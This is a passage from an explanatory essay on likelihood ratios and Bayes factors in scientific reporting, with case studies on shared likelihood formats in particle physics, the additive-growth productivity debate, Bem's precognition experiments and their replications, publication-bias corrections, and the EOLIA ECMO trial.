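Publishing likelihoods also didn't require physicists to settle their differences about probability. The most common analysis in ATLAS is a profile-likelihood fit, a frequentist method that needs no prior for the quantity of interest. A frequentist treats a calibration as more data, while a Bayesian can use it to form a prior for the nuisance parameter. Both can use a full model that includes the calibration data. The Bayesian only has to add a prior for the quantity of interest and a pre-calibration prior for the nuisance parameter. By contrast, a laboratory that adopts the geneticists' classes also has to accept their 10% prior.

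Frequentists and Bayesians do have to accept the same model, including its estimates of how large each systematic error might be. These estimates are sometimes educated guesses. In the example above, the calibration error of 4 might really be 6. Cranmer and colleagues suggest treating the estimates as uncertain too, which would make a combined result less precise when the experiments disagree.

### A common format

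The pyhf format covers only models built from histograms. Some analyses, including studies of Higgs bosons that decay to two photons, use the exact measurements of each event instead. Burgard and colleagues designed HS3, the High-Energy Physics Statistics Serialization Standard, to cover both kinds. Like pyhf, HS3 is based on JSON. An HS3 file lists every parameter, distribution and data set and specifies how they fit together, but leaves the choice of software and statistical method to the user. All 14 of the later ATLAS analyses cited in their June 2026 paper have likelihoods in this format. For one of them, a Higgs measurement, two independently written programs read the file and produced closely matching curves.

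Other conversions have gone less smoothly. The *IRIS-HEP 2026 Statistical Ecosystem Blueprint White Paper* (Feickert and Galli, 2026) reports that files exported from ROOT sometimes break the rules of the standard or lack information needed to rebuild the model. Size is also a problem. Even with the files, few outsiders could repeat a recent CMS combination of Higgs measurements, which has more than 10,000 parameters. Setting it up took 26 gigabytes of memory, and the full set of calculations ran for about two weeks on a computing cluster.

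The hardest problem may be naming errors consistently. If experiment A's file calls the shared calibration error "energy_scale" and experiment B's calls it "reference_shift", a program will treat it as two errors and return the wrong ratio of 55 to 1. If two unrelated errors are both called "syst1", the program will treat them as one and may give an answer that is too cautious. Feickert and Galli list the lack of common names across experiments as an open question, and Cranmer and colleagues found that names were hard to standardise even within one experiment. A format can require a name for every parameter, but physicists still have to work out which names in different papers refer to the same source of error.

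## Is productivity growth exponential? A likelihood ratio supplied by a reader

Economists who study long-run growth have only one history per country, so they have to assume a model of the noise, whereas particle physicists can measure much of the noise in their detectors with calibration data. In a dispute about productivity that began in 2022, that assumption mattered more than the growth models.

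Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of a country's output that its quantities of labour and capital don't explain. Economists usually calculate it from the formula

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is hours worked and α is about 0.3. TFP is A, the number that makes the two sides equal. If labour and capital both grow by 1% and output grows by 3%, TFP has grown by about 2%. Better technology raises it, and so does a better-educated workforce if L counts only hours.

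Since Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, economists have generally assumed that TFP grows exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) argues that it grows by a constant amount instead. With US TFP set to 1 in 1947, he estimates that it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since then. For the first decade this is hard to distinguish from growth of 2.45% a year, since TFP reaches 1.25 under the additive model and 1.27 under the exponential one. By 2019 the figures are 2.8 and 5.7. Under additive growth, the percentage growth rate halves by the time TFP doubles, which would explain the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists.

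### Forecast errors without a likelihood ratio

Philippon relied mainly on forecasts. He fitted both models to US TFP from 1947 to 1983, and the additive one predicted TFP from 1984 to 2019 much more accurately. He then used each model to make a ten-year forecast from every year since 1900, updating its trend as data came in. The typical error was 8.6% of average TFP for the additive model and 10.7% for the exponential one. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger.

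A few weeks later a reader, Ege Erdil, objected that the paper gave no likelihood ratio, so he couldn't tell how far to update. The forecast errors are a poor substitute. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio is the ratio of the two models' typical errors (here 1.24) raised to the power of the number of forecasts. Philippon's 110 or so US forecasts would then favour additive growth by tens of billions to one. But the forecasts overlap, and the period contains only 11 separate decades. Counting one forecast per decade would give a ratio of about 11 to 1. The paper also reports t-statistics and a p-value for a change in the US trend in 1933, but none of these compares the two models directly.

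Erdil therefore calculated three likelihood ratios himself, giving both models the same number of free parameters each time. The last column shows what a reader who started from even odds would believe after updating on each ratio.

| Data and noise assumption | Parameters per model | Likelihood ratio | Probability of additive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US since 1954, constant noise | 2 | 50 for additive | 98% |
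| US since 1954, noise can change over time | 3 | 1.56 for additive | 61% |
| UK over several centuries, four periods | 11 | 3,742 for exponential | 0.03% |

### How the noise produced a ratio of 50

In the first comparison, each model had an average growth rate and a constant level of yearly noise, set in units of TFP for the additive model and in per cent for the exponential model. US growth has become much steadier since the 1950s, a change economists call the Great Moderation. Noise that is constant in units of TFP shrinks as a percentage while TFP rises, so the additive model automatically fits the calmer decades, which the exponential model can't do because its percentage noise stays the same.

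Erdil then added to both models a parameter that lets the noise grow or shrink at a steady rate. The ratio fell from 50 to 1.56, a loss of nearly nine-tenths of the evidence on the log scale.

This effect can be large. Suppose growth fluctuates by 2% a year for 30 years and then by 1% a year for another 30. One model assumes constant noise, and another assumes that the noise halves midway. The likelihood ratio favors the second by about 800 to 1, even though both models forecast the same average growth.

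Philippon had noticed the same pattern and counted it in favour of additive growth. The standard deviation of US growth rates fell from 4.9% before the Second World War to 1.5% afterwards, while the standard deviation of yearly changes in TFP units only fell from 0.13 to 0.11. This is a fair argument if the hypothesis covers the whole process, including noise. But most readers want to know whether future growth will compound, and the Great Moderation could have happened with either kind of trend. Even if both of Erdil's calculations are correct, a reader has to decide what the hypothesis assumes about noise before using 50 or 1.56. A paper could make this choice explicit by reporting the likelihoods of four models, one for each combination of trend and noise.

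Philippon might reply that Erdil fitted his models to the same years he scored them on. Philippon considers such tests uninformative, because both models fit the years from 1947 to 1983 about equally well. But a Bayesian would report that two models fit equally well by giving a likelihood ratio close to 1, and 1.56 is close to 1.

### The long British series

For earlier centuries, Erdil used Philippon's substitute for TFP, which is British GDP per person raised to the power of two-thirds. This substitute relies on assumptions that Philippon calls "heroic", including that hours worked per person are stable. Philippon divides history into periods of additive growth, with breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Erdil gave both models three breaks, with a separate growth rate and noise level for each of the four periods. To be fair to the additive model, he started the search for the best break dates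 at Philippon's dates. The likelihood ratio still favored the exponential model by 3,742 to 1, even though one of that model's breaks did little to improve the fit.

Erdil didn't trust this figure. He had trouble getting the software to search the possible break dates properly, and he wrote that with a ratio this large, the main concern is a failed search or a programming mistake. If a reader thinks there is a 5% chance of an error that makes the result meaningless, and that such an error would favour either model equally often, then even if growth isn't exponential, the analysis has at least a 2.5% chance of favouring the exponential model. She should therefore multiply her odds by no more than about 39.

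We also shouldn't multiply the British and American ratios, because the models behind them differ. Philippon suggests that each new general-purpose technology, such as electricity, resets the yearly increment in proportion to the current level of TFP. This kind of growth is additive for decades but roughly exponential over many centuries.

### Why p-values are easier to report

Erdil suspects that p-values prevail because they require only a null hypothesis. A likelihood ratio also requires a definite alternative, which is harder to think of. This plausibly explains the use of p-values in much of psychology and medicine, where the alternative is often just that some effect exists. It doesn't explain their use in Philippon's paper, which had two explicit models and which Erdil thought was an almost perfect case for a likelihood ratio.

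He also sees a problem in going from likelihood ratios to posteriors, because the true model may not be among those compared. Philippon and two co-authors faced this problem when they produced their own posterior.

### A Bayesian version of the growth paper

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, start with a probability of 0.1 for additive growth. Both their models let the trend drift from year to year. For each year of US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946, each model produces a probability distribution for TFP ten years later. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density the model gave to the actual value. Jones and colleagues add up each model's log scores and call the difference between the totals the log Bayes factor.

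The probability of additive growth stays near 0.1 until about the 1970s, then rises to nearly 1 and remains there, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. With only the data Solow had in 1957, covering 1909 to 1949, the probability hardly moves from the prior. Jones and colleagues conclude that Solow's choice of the exponential model was reasonable at the time. The forecast errors alone wouldn't have supported that conclusion so clearly.

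In their February 2026 draft, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence for additive growth "across countries and time periods". In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they claim strong evidence only for the United States, where they call growth "conditionally additive", and describe the international data as consistent with that pattern.

### Raising the Bayes factor to the power of one quarter

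The posterior doesn't come from Bayes' rule in its usual form. Jones and colleagues multiply the log Bayes factor by 0.25, following a method from Del Negro and other economists:

posterior odds = prior odds × (Bayes factor)^0.25

Their first reason is that Bayes' rule would assume that one of the two models is exactly true, and they don't believe that of either. They say they can reject the strongly accelerating growth of the exponential model, but not models that accelerate more weakly. Their second reason is that their models assume shocks follow a bell curve, which makes the results look more precise than they are. A difference of 3 in the total log score can easily arise from noisy data, yet it corresponds to a Bayes factor of 20, which would raise the probability of additive growth from 10% to 69%. Multiplying the difference by 0.25 first would raise it only to 19%.

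The first reason is serious because a likelihood ratio can strongly favour one of two equally wrong models. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only models on offer give it a 40% or a 60% chance of heads. An ideal method would stay undecided between them, but after 1,000 flips the likelihood ratio favours one by more than 20 to 1 about 82% of the time, and after 10,000 flips about 94% of the time. The 1/k bound on misleading ratios doesn't apply here, because it assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

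Statisticians have found this behaviour in less artificial settings. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) uses it to explain suspiciously high posterior probabilities in studies of how species are related. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) points out that when two models are both wrong, Bayesian inference can favour the worse one for longer than it would if the better one were true.

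*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the US economy, in which one version had received a probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the samples, some version received a probability above 0.99, but five different versions did so across those samples. The economists who published the original comparison seem to have doubted it too, since they kept using a version whose probability was 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues also show mathematically that, for regressions, Bayes factors vary more from sample to sample when the models understate the noise and when their predictions differ widely. This supports the second reason that Jones and colleagues give for tempering.

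Raising a likelihood to a power below 1 is a common remedy. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews several ways to choose the power, some of which aim to make the stated uncertainty match how much estimates would vary in repeated samples. He also warns that more data reduces the influence of the prior but generally doesn't fix a wrong model. Jones and colleagues call a power of 0.25 conservative and describe simulations of how quickly the probability moves at that power. They don't derive it from the errors in their own models, so a reader could reasonably prefer another value.

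### Counting the same decade ten times

The probability that a model gives to a whole series is the probability of the first year's figure, multiplied by the probability of the second year's figure given the first, and so on. The difference between two models' total log scores for one-year forecasts is therefore their log Bayes factor, provided that each forecast uses only earlier data and averages over the model's unknown parameters.

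Ten-year forecasts made every year overlap. The forecast from 1990 for 2000 and the forecast from 1991 for 2001 have nine years in common, so a recession in 1995 would affect both of them, along with eight others. The sum of their log scores therefore isn't the log probability of any set of data, and its exponential is not a Bayes factor in the strict sense.

One way to correct for the overlap is to sort the forecasts by the last digit of the target year. The forecasts for 1910, 1920, 1930 and so on don't overlap, so their scores can be added. There are ten such series, and each gives a legitimate likelihood ratio for much the same history. Jones and colleagues' total in effect multiplies all ten ratios together. As with e-values from laboratories that share data, averaging is safer than multiplying, and averaging the ten log ratios means multiplying the total by 0.1. By this cautious rule,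 a factor of 0.25 is too large to correct for the overlap alone, and it leaves no allowance for wrong models.

The table shows the resulting probability of additive growth for a reader who starts at 10%.

| Difference in total log score | No tempering | Factor of 0.25 | Factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 19% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 58% | 23% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 94% | 45% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 99.5% | 69% |

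Their chart of the US difference only goes up to 30, so the cautious rule would leave considerable doubt. Ten-year forecasts are still a sensible way to judge approximate models, because small errors in the trend accumulate over a decade while yearly noise partly cancels. But they measure how useful a model is for long-term forecasting, which is different from how far its odds should move.

### Whether the volatility test answers Erdil

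In the main analysis, Jones and colleagues estimate the size of the shocks from the full period, including the years they then forecast. They consider this mostly harmless because it affects only the variances. Erdil's result suggests that variances can matter a lot, but a second analysis that uses only past data also gives a probability near 1.

An appendix comes closer to addressing his objection by allowing the yearly noise in both models to change three times, so the exponential model can also fit the Great Moderation. The probability of additive growth again ends near 1, which is evidence against the suggestion that the additive model scores better only because its noise shrinks in percentage terms. But the appendix reports only the tempered probabilities, and the Bayes factor can't be recovered from a probability that rounds to 1. If letting the noise change had cut the difference in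 log scores from 60 to 30, the probability curve would look almost the same at the end. The appendix also keeps the size of the shocks to the trend constant, and these shocks contribute much of the uncertainty in a ten-year forecast.

Another appendix has better evidence about the trend itself. There, Jones and colleagues compare only the central ten-year forecasts, ignoring their uncertainty. The additive model's mean squared error is 0.068, against 0.158 for the exponential model. Different assumptions about noise can't easily explain a gap that large, so the case for additive growth in the United States is probably stronger than Erdil's 1.56 suggests. It's hard to say how much stronger, because these forecasts overlap too. Untempered one-year log scores for both models, each with changing noise, would give readers a usable ratio.

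## Experiments on precognition and the Bayes factors computed for them

Jones and colleagues chose the priors for their own Bayes factor. In a dispute over precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events, two groups applied different priors to the same published results and reached opposite conclusions.

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) describes nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Daryl Bem reversed the usual order of familiar psychological experiments, so that people responded before the event that was supposed to influence them. In the first, 100 people repeatedly chose between two curtains, and after each choice a computer randomly picked which curtain hid a picture. When the picture was erotic, they chose correctly 53.1% of the time (p = 0.01). In the last two, people recalled more of the words that the computer would later select for them to practise. Eight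 of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results, and the average effect across all nine was 0.22 standard deviations.

### Two priors for one set of experiments

In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* (2011), Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues reanalysed the experiments with a default Bayesian t-test, which uses the same prior whatever the subject. If there is an effect, this prior gives a 50% chance that it is larger than one standard deviation in either direction. Of the ten tests (one experiment supplied two), one favoured precognition by more than 3 to 1, three favoured no effect by more than 3 to 1, and six were close to neutral.

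Bem, Utts and Johnson replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that this prior was unrealistic. It gives a 57% chance that the effect is larger than 0.8, which psychologists usually call large, and nobody had claimed that precognition was that strong. Their own prior was a normal curve centred on zero, with a 90% chance that the effect is smaller than 0.5.

The table shows what the two priors imply for three of the experiments and for all nine together. Values above 1 favour precognition.

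| Experiment | Participants | Observed effect | Bayes factor, default prior | Bayes factor, reply's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (curtains) | 100 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 7 (boredom with repeated pictures) | 200 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 9 (word recall) | 50 | 0.42 | 5.9 | 12 |
| All nine, factors multiplied | | | 0.19 | about 6,000 |
| All nine, analysed as one shared effect | | | about 5 million | over 10 million |

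The last two columns differ because the default prior puts much of its probability on large effects, which did not occur. A hypothesis gets a higher Bayes factor when it gave more probability to the observed results. For a reasonably precise study, changing the prior changes the factor roughly in proportion to the prior's density at the observed effect. At an effect of 0.25, the default prior has a density of 0.30 and the reply's prior has a density of 0.94. The ratio is 3.1, which is why the factor for the first experiment rises from 1.6 to 5.0.

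Bem and his co-authors were right that the default prior is a poor fit for precognition. But their own prior still gives modest Bayes factors for most of the individual experiments. Even if a hypothesis had predicted an effect of exactly 0.25, the first experiment would favour it over no effect by only about 22 to 1. Wagenmakers and his co-authors replied in *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* that their sceptical conclusions held across the range of priors they had tried.

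A reader who accepts neither prior can use the estimate of 0.25 and its standard error of 0.10 to calculate an approximate Bayes factor for their own prior.

### Why Bayes factors from separate studies don't multiply

In the table, the choice of prior affects the result much less than the choice between multiplying the Bayes factors and analysing the experiments together. With the default prior, multiplication gives about 5 to 1 against precognition, while a joint analysis gives about 5 million to 1 in favour.

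A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose an effect is either zero or drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two studies each estimate it with a standard error of 1. For an estimate x based on n such studies, averaged together, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is

exp[n²x² / (2(n + 1))] / √(n + 1)

Single estimates of +2 and −2 give the same Bayes factor, 1.9, because the prior is symmetric around zero. If both studies find +2, the product of their factors is 3.7, but the joint factor is 8.3. If one finds +2 and the other −2, the product is still 3.7, which favours an effect, but the average estimate is zero and the joint factor is 0.58, which favours no effect.

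As with the two runs of coin flips, multiplying the Bayes factors gives the wrong answer because the second factor doesn't take the first study's result into account. After a first estimate of +2, the distribution for the effect has mean 1 and variance 0.5. A second estimate of +2 then multiplies the odds by 4.3, and an estimate of −2 multiplies them by 0.30. Researchers can report these factors in the second paper only if they know the first study's result.

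Multiplying the Bayes factors is correct if each study's effect is drawn independently from the prior, so that the first result carries no information about the second effect. In many real cases, the effects vary from study to study but have something in common. The middle row of this table shows the case where half the variance of the effects is shared.

| What the two studies measure | +2 and +2 | +2 and −2 |
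|---|---|---|
| The same effect | 8.3 | 0.58 |
| Effects that partly resemble each other | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Effects drawn afresh (the product) | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Bem's critics and defenders both had this problem. *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* gives a combined Bayes factor of 13,669 for precognition. That is close to the product of the experiments' separate Bayes factors under the paper's prior, and far from the result for a single shared effect. The psychologists Jeffrey Rouder and Richard Morey pointed out in *A Bayes Factor Meta-Analysis of Bem's ESP Claim* (2011) that the default test could not measure the total evidence from several experiments. They developed a version of the test that keeps the same type of prior but assumes a common effect.

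Rouder and Morey analysed each kind of material separately and got Bayes factors in favour of precognition of 3.23 for neutral material, 1.57 for erotic pictures and about 40 for other emotional material. These factors are far below 5 million, partly because each covers only some of the data. Rouder and Morey considered the factor of 40 noteworthy, but orders of magnitude too low to overcome reasonable scepticism.

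### When authors multiply anyway

Some statisticians still recommend multiplication. In *A unified Bayesian framework for interval hypothesis testing in clinical trials*, Chakraborty, Murray and colleagues (2024) multiply each hypothesis's average likelihood in one trial by its average likelihood in the next, which they call "exceptionally simple". They apply this method to two trials comparing an experimental insulin with a standard one. The three hypotheses were that the experimental insulin was better by at least 0.4 percentage points on a measure of blood sugar, that it was worse by at least that much, and that the difference was smaller than 0.4 points either way.

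Their formula gives each trial its own effect, drawn independently of the others. That is a strange assumption when two trials compare the same pair of drugs. If the new insulin did much better than the old one in the first trial, most doctors would expect it to do well in the second. The method carries forward the probability that the drug is better, but discards the first trial's evidence about how much better it is.

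The error is smaller when the hypotheses specify a direction. If the example above allows only positive effects, two estimates of +2 give a product of 12.5 and a joint factor of 16.4. Estimates of +2 and −2 give a product of 1.07 and a joint factor of 0.58. When the studies conflict like this, the product is close to 1 and no longer supports an effect, but the joint factor shows that the two studies together are evidence against an effect.

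Volker and Klugkist (2023), in *Combining Support for Hypotheses over Heterogeneous Studies with Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, have a better reason to multiply Bayes factors. They want to combine studies, such as a survey and an experiment, that test the same theory but use measures too different for their effect sizes to be averaged. They derive a separate hypothesis from the theory for each study, and the product of the Bayes factors measures support for the theory across all the studies.

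Multiplying Bayes factors across studies lets a small study weaken the combined evidence. In their simulations with a medium-sized effect, three studies of 400 people supported the true hypothesis more strongly, on average, than two studies of 800 and one of 25, even though the second set had 425 more participants. A study of 25 people often favours the wrong hypothesis, and its Bayes factor is calculated without the data from the larger studies. An ordinary meta-analysis would give the small study little weight.

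Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025) note in *On Bayes factor functions* that Bayes factors from independent studies generally can't be multiplied together if the studies share one effect. To avoid depending on a single prior, they propose a Bayes factor function, a curve that gives the Bayes factor for a range of hypothesised effect sizes and can be calculated from an ordinary test statistic. For each size, the alternative hypothesis uses a prior that peaks at that size and falls to zero where the effect is zero. A reader who expects an effect of 0.2 and another who expects 0.5 can each find the matching Bayes factor on the same curve.

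Datta and colleagues combine studies by multiplying their Bayes factors, and they state the assumption behind this, which is that each study has its own effect, drawn from a prior that peaks at the same standardised size. They use the data to estimate how widely the effects vary. They try this on 20 replications of a study that tested whether conscientious people persist longer at solving anagrams. The combined curve strongly favours no correlation over even a small one.

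Their priors are two-sided, however, so the direction of the effect is also drawn again each time. One of the 20 sites found a correlation of −0.21 and another found 0.20, and the method treats these results as if they agreed. This hardly matters here because the evidence against a correlation was so strong, but it could matter in a closer case.

Multiplying the curves from different studies becomes safer as the priors get narrower. If each prior covers only a single positive value, the curve is the likelihood function divided by its value at zero. Multiplication is then exact for studies that measure the same effect, as it was for the coin flips. Broader priors may describe a scientist's hypothesis better, but multiplication is no longer exact with them.

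### Larger replications

A joint Bayes factor of 5 million would persuade many sceptics. It is correct only if the nine experiments are a fair sample of what Bem's methods produce, and later experiments suggest they weren't.

*Failing the Future* (Ritchie and colleagues, 2012) repeated Bem's ninth experiment three times, with 150 participants in all, and found no effect. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists eight attempts to replicate Bem's paper, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016), an analysis by proponents, combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories, including Bem's own. It found an average effect size of only 0.09 but calculated a Bayes factor of 5.1 billion in favour of precognition.

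Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, tried to design a replication that both sides would accept. A panel of 15 proponents and 14 opponents agreed on the protocol in advance, and Bem took part. Ten laboratories repeated the curtain experiment with 2,115 participants, and the software sent each result straight to a public archive. In 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, people chose correctly 49.89% of the time.

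Because the choice of prior was disputed, the panel used three. The first gave equal weight to every success rate above 50%, the second came from Bem's 2011 reply, and the third started from what Bem's first experiment had shown about the size of the effect. The team would declare a result only if all three Bayes factors passed 25 to 1 in the same direction and a conventional test agreed. All three factors favoured no effect. Calculated from the success rate, they are roughly 210, 70 and 180.

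The factor of 180 is the most useful for combining evidence. Its prior already includes Bem's first experiment, so a reader can validly multiply it by a factor from that experiment. Under the first prior, that experiment favours precognition by a factor of about 1.2, so the two factors together favour no effect by about 150 to 1.

*Correction to* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) lists several departures from the protocol that an outside auditor found. For instance, one of the project's own auditors had ties to a participating laboratory. These lapses would have mattered more if the experiment had found precognition.

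An even larger project, *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025), ran the curtain experiment online in three studies with 26,483 participants. The first study had two versions, and with the prior from Bem's reply, their results favoured no effect by 38 to 1 and 159 to 1. The second ratio is higher because participants in that version did worse than chance, at 49.48%, and the alternative hypothesis allowed only for success rates above 50%.

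The team then wondered whether people might be avoiding the pictures. A second study of 127,000 trials found 49.65%, which was significant in a two-sided test (p = 0.013). A third, with 217,800 trials, found 50.07%. Walleczek and colleagues think the second result was more likely a false positive or other methodological artifact than a real effect. A Bayes factor would have suggested this even before the third study. With a two-sided version of the prior from Bem's reply, the second study's data favour no effect by about 4 to 1 despite the significant p-value, because a deviation of 0.35 percentage points is much smaller than most effects that are likely under that prior.

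Simply combining Bayes factors gives these replications little effect, even though they look decisive. Dividing 5.1 billion by 70 still leaves about 70 million to 1 in favour of precognition. This calculation is crude because the factors don't strictly multiply, but a proper joint analysis of the published estimates could have a similar problem, since a few good studies may not outweigh a large, biased literature. The reader has to doubt the 5.1 billion, as Erdil doubted his ratio of 3,742. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that selective reporting would produce such a literature without any precognition, she shouldn't let that literature multiply her odds by more than about 10.

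### How selection changes a likelihood

Suppose a study reports an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1, and a reader compares a true effect of 2 with no effect. The ordinary likelihood ratio is 7.4 in favour of the effect. Now suppose journals publish only estimates above 1.645, the usual threshold for a one-sided test. The reader should then ask how probable the estimate is among published studies, so she divides each likelihood by the chance of publication:

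likelihood given publication = ordinary likelihood / probability of passing the threshold

A study passes 64% of the time if there is a real effect of 2, and only 5% of the time if there is no effect. But when there is no effect, the studies that pass tend to have estimates just above the threshold, as this one is. Correcting for the threshold gives a ratio of 0.58, so the same estimate now slightly favours no effect. Ten papers with this result would give a combined ratio of nearly 500 million to 1 for the effect if the reader ignores the threshold, but about 240 to 1 against it if she takes it into account.

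Bayes factors have this problem because the likelihoods do. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* concedes that researchers can "hack" Bayes factors just as they can p-values, and treats the dispute over Bem's experiments as a subtler case.

In practice, nobody knows the rule that determined which results were published. Selection models estimate it from the results by looking for a suspicious shortage of estimates on the wrong side of a significance threshold. Other methods use study size. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so selection makes published effects shrink as studies grow. Bem's experiments show this pattern, with an effect of 0.42 with 50 participants and 0.09 with 200. A method called PET fits a straight line to the effects and their standard errors, then extends it to a standard error of zero, as if the study were infinitely large. For Bem's nine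 experiments, this gives an estimate of about −0.2, with a standard error of nearly 0.2. PEESE, a related method, uses the squares of the standard errors.

These methods often disagree, so a researcher can choose the one that gives the answer she wants. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages over them instead. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Bem's experiments with 36 models. In each model, the effect is either present or absent, and either constant or variable across experiments. Each of these four combinations appears with nine assumptions about publication: no bias, six selection models, PET and PEESE. Models that predict the data better get more weight. The final Bayes factor compares all the models that include an effect with those that don't.

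Bartoš and colleagues also vary the width of the prior on the effect, which the two sides had argued about in 2011. Without a correction for bias, the Bayes factor for precognition is above 100 at almost every width. With the correction, it is close to or below 1 across the whole range. When the experiments are analysed together, the conclusion therefore depends far more on the assumption about selective reporting than on the width of the prior. The paper's method computes the Bayes factor across the range of widths by fitting only one extra model, which took about a second for the uncorrected analysis. Papers therefore now have little reason to report a Bayes factor for only a single width.

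A corrected Bayes factor near 1 means that Bem's nine experiments should leave a reader's odds on precognition about where they were. The case against the effect comes from the large replications.

It is harder to say how far to trust such corrections in general. Small studies can find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as researchers using more intensive treatments when they have fewer patients. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues compared 15 meta-analyses in psychology with large replications whose results were published regardless of outcome. The effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large on average, and three common corrections helped little. Bartoš and co-authors later applied model averaging to the same 15 cases and came much closer to the replications on average. This is encouraging, but an average over 15 topics can hide large errors on individual topics,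 and no correction can recover much from a handful of small studies.

### The Reproducibility Project

Similar methods lead to a different interpretation of psychology's best-known replication effort, the Reproducibility Project, which repeated 100 published studies in 2015. Significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications, and many people took this to mean that most of the original findings were false.

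Alexander Etz and Joachim Vandekerckhove, in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project: Psychology* (2016), calculated Bayes factors for 72 of the original studies and their replications. For the originals, they averaged over several models of publication bias, ranging from no bias to one in which nonsignificant results are never published. They did not correct the replications, because the project reported those regardless of outcome. They called evidence strong if the Bayes factor was at least 10 in favor of either hypothesis.

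| Strength of evidence | Share of the 72 pairs |
|---|---|
| Weak in both the original and the replication | 64% |
| Strong in the original only | 15% |
| Strong in the replication only | 10% |
| Strong in both | 11% |

By this measure, 75% of the pairs agreed, mostly because both studies provided only weak evidence. After the correction, only about a quarter of the original studies provided strong evidence for an effect, although nearly all had been statistically significant. No replication provided strong evidence that there was no effect. Many of the "failed" replications were too small to distinguish a modest effect from no effect.

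Sample size also explained much of the disagreement. Whenever only one study in a pair gave strong evidence, it was the one with more participants. The threshold of 10 is as arbitrary as 0.05. Etz and Vandekerckhove also used a broad prior, much like the one Bem objected to, which makes small effects harder to support. A narrower prior would move some pairs to other rows, but it could not make most of these studies informative, because a reader who starts at even odds and sees a Bayes factor of 2 ends up with a probability of only 67%.

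## A trial of artificial lung support, and what meta-analysis needs from a paper

Medical trials can also be too small to settle the question they were designed to answer, but doctors still have to decide how to treat patients. EOLIA, a trial published in 2018, tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). An ECMO machine pumps blood out of the body, adds oxygen, removes carbon dioxide and returns the blood to a vein. Doctors use it when the lungs fail so badly that a ventilator can't keep a patient alive, or can do so only at pressures that injure the lungs further.

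### A result just short of significance

EOLIA enrolled 249 patients with very severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, a kind of lung failure that often follows pneumonia. The trial randomly assigned 124 of them to early ECMO and 125 to conventional ventilation, with ECMO allowed as a last resort. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, 44 patients in the ECMO group (35%) and 57 in the control group (46%) died within 60 days. The relative risk, which is the risk of death in the ECMO group divided by the risk in the control group, was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.04, p = 0.09).

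The investigators had planned for a larger effect, a fall in mortality from 60% to 40%. The monitoring board stopped the trial at three-quarters of its maximum size because it was unlikely to show a reduction that large. Also, 35 control patients got ECMO after their condition worsened, which probably made the two groups' results more alike.

The trial's official result was that early ECMO did not significantly reduce mortality. One editorial concluded that its routine use was "not superior to the use of ECMO as a rescue maneuver", while another said that "ECMO probably has some benefit in this context". *Unsuccessful and Successful Clinical Trials in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* reports that the trial reduced enthusiasm for the treatment.

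A reader who hears only "not significant" can still calculate an update, but it points the wrong way. If ECMO cuts the risk of death by a third, as the investigators hoped, a trial with EOLIA's precision had a 31% chance of a nonsignificant result. If ECMO does nothing, the chance was 95%. The bare verdict therefore favours no effect by 3.1 to 1. The published estimate and interval favour the one-third reduction over no effect, also by 3.1 to 1. (The raw death counts give a relative risk of 0.78 and a ratio of 2.3, presumably because the published analysis allowed for the interim looks at the data.)

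### The Bayesian reanalysis

Later that year, Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, calculated the probability that ECMO reduces mortality. Nobody had surveyed doctors' opinions before the trial, so the team made priors to represent several typical positions and expressed most of them as the results of imaginary earlier trials.

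| Prior | Equivalent earlier trial | Probability of benefit before EOLIA | After EOLIA, as published | After EOLIA, from the published interval alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly sceptical | 264 patients, no difference | 50% | 88% | 87% |
| Sceptical | 100 patients, no difference | 50% | 93% | 92% |
| Nearly flat | Practically no data | 50% | 96% | 95% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 264 patients, risk 22% lower | 95% | 99% | 99% |
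| Strongly enthusiastic | 100 patients, risk 33% lower | 95% | 99% | 99% |

Goligher and colleagues regard the first prior as the limit of reasonable scepticism, since it carries more weight than EOLIA. The probability of a large benefit, meaning that ECMO cuts the risk by at least a third, is much lower and depends more on the prior, ranging from 0% to 22% in the same five rows.

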